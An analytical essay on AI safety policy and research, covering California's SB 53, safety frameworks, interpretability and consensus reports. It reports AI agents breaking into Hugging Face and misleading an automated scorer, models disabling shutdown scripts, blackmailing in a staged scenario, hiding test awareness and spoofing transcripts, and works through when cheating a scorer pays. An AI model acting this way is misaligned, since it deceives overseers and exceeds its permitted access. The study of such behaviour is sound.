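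Companies have also weakened their promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training a model whenever it couldn't show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, criticises clauses that let a company lower its safeguards if a rival reaches the same abilities without them. Such clauses reflect real competitive pressure, but the least careful company can then lower the standard for the others. SB 53 doesn't prevent this. A large developer must follow its framework, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Because a developer can be fined for breaking its framework, it has some reason to promise less.

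Another difficulty is judging whether a model has reached a threshold. In his post *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz, who writes as Zvi, agreed with Anthropic's decision about which safeguards that model needed, but thought the company's process for deciding was "breaking down" and might well lead to the wrong decision for the next model.

Mengesha mainly objects that frameworks are written as if prevention will work. For example, they include no plan for a model that copies itself out of a company's computers but then fails to improve itself. They also don't set out what the company's rivals, cloud providers or the government will do in an emergency. Mengesha proposes a public registry of scenarios in which each of them would file its response in advance. Experiments in which people contribute money to avert a shared disaster give one reason to expect too little preparation. When people don't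 know how much money is enough, cooperation collapses, even among those who want it to succeed. AI companies are in a similar position, because nobody knows exactly which ability would make a model catastrophic.

OpenAI had a published framework when its agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. This supports Mengesha's view that a company also needs to know what to do after a failure. It doesn't prove that frameworks are useless, since they may have prevented other incidents.

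### California's expert report

California shows most clearly what happens to expert advice, because both the advice and the drafts of the law are public. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked a group of academics to help the state find a better approach. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, led the group. It published a draft in March 2025 and the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June. The report took no position on any particular bill. It recommended making AI companies disclose more, drawing on lessons from other industries, including tobacco, whose companies had hidden what they knew about the harm they caused.

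State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, then rewrote a more modest bill, SB 53, to include many of these ideas. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", which is the kind of direct evidence researchers look for in process tracing. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added more of the ideas. Developers would have to state the capability thresholds they used and whether they could still shut down a model in an emergency. Amendments in early September then removed or narrowed many provisions.

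| The report's advice | What SB 53 requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Make developers disclose their safety practices | Published frameworks and a report on each new frontier model | Public summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, which go to the state in confidence |
| Encourage assessment by third parties | A description of how the developer uses outside assessors | The independent audits that an earlier draft required from 2030, and legal protection for outside researchers |
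| Protect whistleblowers | Protection for employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical incidents | Contractors and most other employees |
| Set up a system for reporting harmful events | Reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Many incidents that injure nobody |
| Make sure thresholds can change | Yearly recommendations to legislators | The attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers |

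Every piece of advice in the table had some influence on the law, but none was adopted in full. The July requirement to disclose whether a company could shut down its model does not appear in the committee's September summary. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the revenue threshold for a "large" developer rose from $100 million to $500 million.

The committee says these changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) concentrates on the late changes that reduced the number of people the law protects. But one AI company, Anthropic, supported the bill. Three advocacy groups, including Encode Justice and the Secure AI Project, sponsored it, so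 this was also a case in which advocates had research to work with.

The experts' recommendations gave Wiener a version of regulation that Newsom had in effect asked for, which must have made a second veto less likely. It is harder to know whether California would have passed a similar law without them. New York's legislature passed its own bill on safety frameworks in June 2025, a few days before the final California report came out. Several companies were already publishing frameworks, so requiring them by law was an obvious step. The report probably affected the timing and contents of California's law more than whether the state would eventually pass one.

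It also kept some of its contributors involved. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie study of how the state is implementing SB 53, has twelve co-authors, including Cuéllar and Scott Singer, one of the report's lead writers. People who had written general advice in 2025 were studying its implementation a year later, as Dafoe's field-building model would predict.

Outside researchers may gain less from the law than the report's emphasis on disclosure suggests. The California Legislature exempted incident reports, whistleblowers' reports and companies' assessments of internal risks from the state's public-records law. Scholars will see yearly summaries that don't name the companies, so they won't be able to use them to connect a failure to a particular model, which Strauss and his colleagues had hoped to do.

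### The first incident the law missed

SB 53 had been in force for about half a year when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The law did not cover the attack, and Wiener calls that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The gap is partly due to how the law defines a critical incident. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm: death or injury from stolen model weights, death or injury from a loss of control, or harm from a catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage). The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that breaks into another company's computers and hurts nobody can easily fall outside all four.

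An earlier draft had been broader, but one of the September amendments limited some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". This compromise helped the bill become law, but it excluded the near misses from which the state could have learned most. Incident reporting was still a sound idea. The EU's Code of Practice asks companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

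The compromise is defensible because SB 1047, though stricter, protected nobody after the veto, whereas SB 53 required the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a system for receiving reports, and legislators could amend the law later. Politicians became more willing to strengthen it after there had been an incident. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to toughen the law it had once opposed. The following month, Newsom ordered new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Researchers had proposed audits and shutdown plans years earlier, and it was the attack, rather than new proof in a paper, that made them politically possible.

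The result was a second set of recommendations in November. The state consulted four outside experts on them, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political theorist Rob Reich. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards itself, require independent testing during training as well as after release, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. In Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026), one supporter, Andrew Freedman, says "the time for navel-gazing is over". Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

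But one of the proposals comes from some of the oldest speculation in the field. The state would gain the power to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. This is close to the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described in 1965, when no official could have acted on it. Before the state can enforce the cap, legislators will need a definition that an inspector can apply, including how much human involvement is enough and what kind. Otherwise, if an engineer spends five minutes approving a model's plan for its successor, the company could argue that there was human input and that the cap doesn't apply.

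## What technical safety research shows about theory and practice

Nobody has yet been able to check the 1965 prediction behind California's proposed cap on self-improving AI. There is now a good deal of evidence on two other old predictions: that AI systems will exploit flaws in how people score them, and that they will pursue useful intermediate goals that nobody assigned.

### Gaming the score

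In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess. The robot could earn that reward by cleaning the room or by closing its eyes. Any score only approximates what the designers want, and training strengthens whatever raises the score. As a system gets better at finding strategies, it also gets better at finding the ones its designers forgot to rule out. Small programs had already exploited their scores in this way. In the early 1980s, a rule inside Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, earned a high rating by adding its own name to discoveries that other rules had made.

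Large models cheat as well. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that when METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5, an automated review of the model's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. The attack on Hugging Face followed a year later. In OpenAI's first account, reported by The Decoder, the agents broke in to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. METR's investigation in August 2026 pointed to a different main motive. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) says that the agents found a universal way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the automated scorer accept the results. noze's summary of the report, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, also says the apparent motive was to understand how the scorer worked.

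A small calculation with invented numbers shows why the scorer might matter more than the answers. Suppose that a cheat earns 1 point if it goes unnoticed and loses *k* points if the scorer detects it, which happens with probability *d*. Its expected score is

(1 − *d*) − *d* × *k*

If *d* and *k* are both 0.5, cheating is worth 0.25 points, less than the 0.4 points for an honest attempt with a 40% chance of success. But METR estimated that the intended method could not work on 30–40% of the test's targets. On those, an honest attempt is worth nothing, so cheating is the better option. Misleading the scorer lowers *d*, and at *d* = 0.1 a cheat is worth 0.85 points, more than the honest attempt even on an ordinary task. A model need not calculate any of this to cheat, because training may have left it with habits that used to score well.

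### Goals that nobody assigned

The second prediction goes back at least to Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which argued that a system with almost any goal is more likely to reach it if it stays switched on, keeps the same goal and gains more resources. Alexander Turner and colleagues later gave a mathematical version. If shutdown leads to one outcome, staying on leaves nine others open, and the system's goal ranks all ten at random, there is a 90% chance that the top-ranked outcome requires the system to stay on. This result depends on the ranking being random, but developers train systems towards particular behaviour, and a system trained to accept shutdown may rank that outcome first.

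Experiments on shutdown have given mixed results. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes one in which a model working through a list of maths problems learns that the computer will shut it down before it can finish. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down, although its behaviour looked like an example of Omohundro's argument. When they added that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted. Google DeepMind couldn't examine those models and guessed that they might treat the script as another coding puzzle.

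Other evidence comes from scenarios that researchers designed to elicit bad behavior from a model. In Anthropic's best-known example, which Segerie shows to policymakers, models that were about to be replaced blackmailed an executive. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying the purpose was to have something vivid to describe to policymakers. The experiment showed that models could behave this way, but it wasn't designed to measure how often they would in ordinary use.

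The Hugging Face attack was much less staged. About 1,200 agents used a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 joined the attack. Nobody had told them to organise or to gain access to other computers, but both helped them pursue a better score. This is close to what Omohundro described, although the final goal was only to pass a test. Some of the behaviour fits his description less well. About 500 agents on the board didn't take part, and at least one reasoned that the activity was malicious and it should stay away. Some agents that considered their own attempts spoiled took risks to help the others, which self-preservation gives little reason to expect.

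### What the predictions left open

Theorists were better at predicting the kind of behaviour than its timing, frequency or cause. For many years they had discussed whether a system might behave well only because it recognised a test. Google DeepMind says nobody observed this before 2025, apart from minor examples. A developer in 2015 could have learned from the theory that test results might one day be misleading, but not when to start worrying or how much to spend on the problem.

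The older arguments also tended to assume a system with one stable goal. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a January 2026 study by Anthropic, examines whether failing systems will systematically pursue goals that people didn't intend or take nonsensical actions that serve no goal. The difference matters for prevention because removing an incentive to cheat might stop a system that cheats to get a higher score, but it wouldn't help with one whose errors follow no pattern.

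Evidence for a prediction also doesn't settle how dangerous today's models are. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned but remained very worried about later ones. METR has since asked companies to log incidents and to investigate what "motives" lay behind the most serious ones and how training and deployment produced those motives. Investigators can draw hypotheses from the theory, but they need transcripts and experiments to choose among them.

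A correct theory also has to reach the people who monitor the computers. Omohundro made his argument 18 years before OpenAI's engineers missed the early signs that their agents were misbehaving.

### Google DeepMind's practical turn

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, so they might be able to tell confusion from a hidden goal. For years their most ambitious aim was to reverse-engineer a network completely, as a programmer might recover readable code from a finished program. Individual neurons, the small units in a network, seemed a poor place to start because some responded to unrelated things. One in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was "superposition", the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping groups of neurons.

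Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders. A language model represents a piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, *x*. The autoencoder is a second network that translates *x* into a few active "features", *f*, and then rebuilds an approximate copy, *x̂*. In a common version, training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* × Σ|*fᵢ*|

The first term measures the error in the copy, the second measures the total strength of the active features, and *λ* sets the balance between them. Researchers hoped that each feature would stand for one understandable concept.

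Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on this method. The team measured progress mainly by the trade-off between error and sparsity, but later decided that this had taught it little, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for the features to be useful. Practical tests were more informative. The team had expected a classifier built from a few features to handle unfamiliar data better, but it mostly didn't. The features still helped researchers discover things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it had stored facts about. The team reduced its work on the method because the benefits didn't seem to justify the field's investment.

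In December 2025 the team recommended that researchers choose a "North Star", an intermediate aim that would help advanced AI go well, and a "proxy task", a test on today's models that shows whether they are getting closer to that aim. It advised them to try the simplest methods first. If researchers start from curiosity instead, the team recommended that they set a time limit in advance and then look for a task that could prove them wrong. The team aims for two weeks itself but says the best length varies. It wants work to produce benefits within about ten years and gives particular weight to the chance that artificial general intelligence will arrive in two to five. It also argues that frequent feedback would be useful even if artificial general intelligence were 20 years away.

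Its main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's tests had fallen to 0%, apparently because it recognised the tests. Researchers compared its internal activity on a single pair of contrasting prompts, which gave them a direction associated with being tested. They subtracted this direction while the model ran, and the rate rose to about 8%. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than this much simpler method. The model's true rate may not be 8%, because the direction might also have contained something related to misbehaviour. Google DeepMind thinks this unlikely but says researchers have to check for it.

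A proxy task tests whether a method works, but it doesn't require anyone to say who will use the result, so a team could follow all of this advice and still produce a method that no company adopted. The Sonnet audit both tested a method and was tied to a decision, since it took place before Anthropic released the model.

### Anthropic's shorter horizon

A year later, on 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. Its main aim had been to understand fully how neural networks work. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

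One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less reliable for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and a transcript may not be enough. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined in the Hugging Face case were spoofed.

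The team also had better tools for this work than for a full explanation, which had proved difficult. Some of these tools translate a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a list of internal numbers in words and another to recover the numbers from the description. If the second copy succeeds, the description must contain much of the information in the numbers. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers used the method to find cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic already uses such tools in its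 monitors, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

Anthropic still does basic science. It studies how models think and how they generalise from their training, which could help it predict the effects of a training method before using it.

### Better news about neurons

In the two months before Anthropic's announcement, other researchers had found reasons to be more hopeful about the older aim. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who helped find the original evidence for superposition, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field, himself included, had misread it. Each neuron has two "poles", one for positive and one for negative activity. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. Many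 apparent mixtures of jobs turned out to be one job that had expanded into related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in networks being understandable. But researchers elsewhere had reached compatible results. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had found that neurons describe a model as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, both at Anthropic) examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper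 and the Gospel writer John. Its inputs alone seem to mix two subjects, but in both cases it adds the name "John" to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

Convincing descriptions of a network's parts can still mislead. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that several standard methods produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks with random settings. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which ordinary statistical methods produced apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish. In Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) guard against this by comparing neurons with random directions and testing whether descriptions predict when a neuron will fire.

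The number of neurons involved is a further difficulty. Goodfire's team kept only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the parts of one model it tested, and the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in 23 models. The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons for each token. An investigator may understand each neuron and still not know how they combine to produce a decision. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised Goodfire's work but pointed out that interpretability was originally meant to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that works on ordinary text might fail in those situations.

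*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also tests neurons on safety tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on examples. Using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour. Most of the methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge appeared to hide it instead, which would matter to a regulator relying on such a method.

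Google DeepMind's practical tests showed that sparse autoencoders were disappointing, but couldn't show whether the belief that had made them seem necessary was wrong. Cammarata found the likely mistake through basic research, by spending months on old circuits that many researchers considered settled.

### The defence of basic science

Interpretability as a whole had sceptics before the practical turn. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) defended the field, writing that its successes were multiplying while others still responded with anything from scepticism to dismissal. When Google DeepMind published its new approach a few months later, one commenter objected that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they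 had developed the theories, and that a rule requiring work to prove useful within ten years might have stopped them. Another reader answered that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps, and that people can reduce AI risk a lot without first understanding intelligence.

The DeepMind team accepts part of the objection. Its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs, but agree that some people should do it. They expect curiosity-driven work to attract too many researchers because it is enjoyable. They have no count of researchers to support this, and say it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

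One of the DeepMind team's own examples supports giving researchers more freedom. A project that Lindsey supervised began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" personality is, and the researchers spent a month or two exploring without a clear goal. They found a direction inside the model that seemed to represent the personality, and could then test whether strengthening it made the model harder to manipulate. A strict two-week limit might have ended the project. The team replies that Lindsey's group is more likely than most to find something because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models. If so, the right amount of freedom depends partly on who is doing the research.

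### What METR learned from withheld examples

Access to a company can change researchers' conclusions as well as speed up their work. In October 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's risk report in which the company argued that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had welcomed the report for disclosing a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that the company could have kept to itself. But METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

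METR's best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A simple model shows how the examples could matter a great deal without changing the headline. Suppose that there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, and multiply this by the chance that monitoring misses a serious attempt and the chance that the model is capable enough to succeed. All the numbers are invented:

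| Chance that the model is capable enough | Risk if monitoring misses 10% | Risk if monitoring misses 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.08% |
| 50% | 1% | 4% |

The risk from a weak model is low whether monitoring is good or poor, but with a strong model, poor monitoring adds three percentage points to the risk. An outsider who read only that the risk was "low" would not know which part of the argument to recheck when the next model arrived.

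Private evidence sometimes counts in a company's favor. In 2025, OpenAI's answers to a list of questions increased METR's confidence in its assessment of GPT-5. But readers can't check examples they haven't seen. A company can also limit what reviewers examine, as OpenAI did when it chose which week of activity the Hugging Face investigation would cover.

### From models to laws

Google DeepMind's advice depends on experiments that take days. Researchers can change one sentence in a prompt, run Gemini again and see whether it still disables the script. They can't go back and test a different version of SB 53 in California, and it may take years to see that a law works. Findings about institutions also go out of date, unlike findings about a particular model. The neuron that adds "John" will do so in every copy of that model, but an agency unwilling to regulate AI may change its position under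 a new director.

Some legal work can be tested quickly, however. Before legislators vote on a definition, a drafter can apply it to a list of past and imagined incidents. A drafter could have used either of the old predictions to imagine an agent that breaks into another company's computers to improve its score and injures nobody. If someone had applied SB 53's final definition of a critical incident to that case, they would have seen the gap before the attack on Hugging Face. The example would have come from theory, but finding the mistake would also have required knowing the bill's wording.

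The argument about scores also applies, by analogy, to legal rules. A company that faces a fine for breaking its own safety framework can avoid the fine by promising less, much as the robot can close its eyes. Unlike the robot, a company can also lobby to change the rule, so legal researchers need political knowledge that the technical theory doesn't include.

METR's experience with unpublished evidence probably applies most directly. Stelling and colleagues had to score companies' safety frameworks from their published text. Each company's records of who overruled whom before a release might have raised or lowered those scores.

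## Consensus reports and other ways of joining research to policy

A legislator who wonders whether companies can still monitor their models is unlikely to read METR's review or Google DeepMind's experiments, so someone has to gather the findings and put them in a form the legislator can use. Some researchers do this by advising officials or taking government jobs, and California asked a group of academics for a report. Others have tried to do it for many governments at once.

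### The International AI Safety Report

The best-known attempt is the report that Yoshua Bengio chairs. Governments asked for it at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, and the first full edition came out in January 2025. According to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), more than 30 people wrote it and outside specialists commented on early drafts. A combined draft then went to a panel of experts nominated by governments and international bodies, to senior researchers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GovAI. The writers decided which comments to accept.

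Governments therefore chose the subject and some of the reviewers but did not control the text. Under the rules for the first edition, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair picked the writers and had the final say on scope and wording. Panel members who still disagreed with a near-final draft could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

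The same rules forbid policy recommendations. They give no reason, but the likely one is that the participating governments want different policies. The 2026 edition lists 29 countries that nominated experts, including China and several EU members but not the United States. If the report had recommended licensing advanced models, governments that opposed licensing would have had a reason to dispute the evidence too. The disadvantage is that officials learn what a safeguard can do but not whether to require it. Bengio and his co-authors describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. More evidence can make the dilemma less severe, but the choice also depends on which mistake a government considers worse.

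The second edition covers less than the first. It concentrates on risks from the most capable systems and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly because the United Nations now has a scientific panel with a wider remit. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2024) had already called the original project's scope narrow. The narrower scope makes the report less useful to some officials, since most of the American state committees' reports had raised discrimination as a concern.

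Some evidence suggests that people who work on policy use the report. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 post on the OECD's website, cites the report's finding that tests often fail to predict how AI performs in the real world. The post also lists what governments have done about testing, such as an order President Trump signed in June 2026 to set up a voluntary framework for the government to test leading models. But the post doesn't attribute any of these measures to the report, and Britain and the United States founded their safety institutes in 2023, before the report was published.

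### Priorities without a ranking

The Singapore Consensus deals with what researchers should study next. For the 2026 edition, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) began with a draft based on the International AI Safety Report and other recent lists of research priorities. They sent it to a 14-member steering committee and to everyone at a two-day meeting in Singapore in May, then revised it several times. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes.

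These companies and countries compete, so agreement among their researchers is informative. They agreed, for instance, on the need for tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and for ways to check the AI systems that developers use to supervise other AI. They also made society's ability to withstand failures a separate area of research, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough. Agreement between the Singapore document and the International AI Safety Report is less informative, because one drew on the other and Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao had senior roles in both.

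The writers admit in their conclusion that not all contributors agree on how to prioritise the research, which is a serious gap in a list of priorities. The document covers seven policy areas, from cyberattacks to mental health, with several lines of research in each, and a funder who can afford only two of them gets little help in choosing.

They also say that researchers had for years predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and known how to mitigate them, but that market incentives had not been enough to prevent them. The conclusion doesn't name these incidents, but those described elsewhere in the document include sexual deepfakes and chatbots that supported vulnerable people's harmful beliefs. For harms like these, the remark supports Segerie's view that political will is scarcer than research. On the sexual abuse of children through AI images, the contributors consider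 the science fairly mature and say that the main challenges are common standards, adoption, and safeguards that people can't easily remove. For models that recognise tests, however, researchers are still looking for a reliable method that companies could adopt.

The contributors hope the document will guide funding. Someone could check whether it does by comparing grant subjects before and after its publication, although the incidents of 2026 would probably have moved money towards the same subjects anyway.

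### A conference modelled on the climate panel

Bommasani (2025) argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that the International AI Safety Report collects evidence and records existing agreement, but that no established body brings AI researchers together to work through their disagreements about policy. Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who belongs to that report's writing group, wants NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, to do this. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in 2024.

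The model for these reports is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors from a mix of disciplines, institutions and regions. The authors meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by argument instead of voting. They express uncertainty in standard terms tied to probabilities, such as "likely" for a chance of at least 66%. After outside review, governments go through the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the evidence.

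Bommasani suggests that NeurIPS start much smaller, with a working group that meets throughout the year, a special track for papers that survey researchers' opinions or examine conflicting evidence, and debates at the conference. The first topics would be technical questions that laws already depend on. For example, the EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most powerful models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers haven't agreed which methods those are. They also disagree about whether training compute is a good basis for a legal threshold.

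Some researchers will object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy. Bommasani replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy and has often taken on new subjects. Others will say that the field is too divided, since some experts expect AI to displace human labour entirely by 2027 and others see it as a normal technology. Bommasani answers that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first, and that people who disagree about a danger can still agree on how to measure it. The second reply is fairly convincing for tests and thresholds, but less so for the probability of catastrophe, because climate scientists had long temperature records to check their theories against.

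NeurIPS also depends heavily on the AI industry for money, and many of its attendees work in that industry. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage this much as it handles conflicts of interest in peer review. But stopping someone from reviewing a colleague's paper is easier than finding enough experts on a safety test who don't work for a company that would have to pass it.

### Tools that laws take for granted

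Some rules can't work until somebody invents the tools they require. Research on such tools is often called technical AI governance, and laws largely determine its questions. In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) identified the technical tasks that policy documents from the EU, the United States and China relied on, and compared them with the state of research. Both the EU and the United States required developers to notify the government about very large models, but no method existed to verify whether a company was training one. Chinese rules required recommendation services to promote mainstream values, but nobody knew how to make a model follow a given set of values consistently.

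A researcher who starts this way has a clear user as long as the law lasts. The American reporting rule is gone, but the European one remains. A way to verify training runs would also help enforce the international halt that MIRI wants, so the research could still be useful after the rule that prompted it has ended.

Some of these tools were closer to use by 2026. According to the Singapore contributors, developers could give outside auditors secure access to a model without exposing its secrets. Ideally, the auditor would never see the model's parameters, and the developer would never see the test questions, so it couldn't train the model to pass. Somebody still has to build these systems and decide how much access each kind of test requires. Researchers are less prepared for California's proposed cap on AI that designs its own successor. They still need to develop even basic measures of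 how far a company has automated its research, such as how it divides the work between people and AI.

Reuel and colleagues show that governments have written rules that need such tools, but the tools may still go unused once they exist. The Singapore contributors already see a gap between the auditing systems that are possible and those in use. A regulator could close that gap by making secure access a condition of compliance. To do so, it would need staff who understood the tools well enough to require them.

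### Fifteen minutes to read a brief

The Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting tried to tie research more closely to a particular decision. In *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy*, the organiser of its 2026 competition complains that much AI policy work amounts to a literature review with high-level suggestions. An official may have 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation.

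The post divides a government decision into eight stages. Someone identifies a problem, others publicise it, officials start to monitor it and then alert their superiors, leaders ask for options, officials write advice, a leader decides, and officials carry out the decision. Most AI safety work stops after the first two stages. The organiser recommends going straight to writing the advice, or even a draft law, so that less of an idea gets lost as it passes between groups.

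For the competition, the centre supplied five forecasts on subjects including autonomous weapons, jobs and biological threats. Participants chose one and wrote advice for a named political leader, using a four-page template similar to those officials use. The advice had to set out options and recommend one. Judges with experience in fields such as energy, national security and AI policy graded the 29 entries.

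The organiser planned to take the best entries to decision-makers but reported no decision that had changed as a result. The case for skipping the early stages rests mostly on the organiser's experience in policy. It fits the experiment in which Brazilian mayors received a ready-made letter, though that letter was also backed by several trials. A usable format does not guarantee useful advice, either. The entries the organiser singled out included one on India's exposure to a crash in the AI chip market and another that argued for a national supply of offensive hacking tools, which could easily add to the danger.

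The organiser describes policy as a pair of predictions, one about what will happen and one about how much an intervention would change it, and wants advisers to state both. This feature of the format deserves wider use. In the competition, professional forecasters made the first prediction and entrants had to make the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack that would cost £2 billion has a 10% chance of happening, and that a £30 million measure would reduce the chance to 8%. The measure would prevent £40 million of expected damage, so it is worth buying. If it reduced the chance only to 9%, it would prevent £20 million and wouldn't be worth buying, so the decision in this example depends on the second prediction.

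### What agreement can hide

Suppose five of ten experts put the chance of a disaster at 1% and the other five put it at 41%. The average is 21%, but the strongest statement all ten would sign is that the chance is at least 1%. A rule that is justified only if the chance exceeds 10% would look sensible to an official who saw the average. An official who saw only the agreed statement would reject the rule as wasteful, without learning that half of the experts would support it.

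Critics of the IPCC have described a similar problem. Its authors can agree most easily on numerical estimates of expected outcomes, so their reports may play down more extreme possibilities. Bommasani acknowledges that AI experts also disagree most about extreme risks. A panel on AI could therefore be weakest on these risks, which worry many of its members.

Writers can reduce the problem by printing disagreements next to the conclusions. The UK AI Security Institute did this in its account of a meeting of government institutes in San Diego. It reported that participants agreed evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but disagreed about how flexible the templates for evaluators' reports should be. This is more helpful than a dissenting footnote deep in a long report, because a busy official could easily miss the footnote.

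### Whether consensus comes too late

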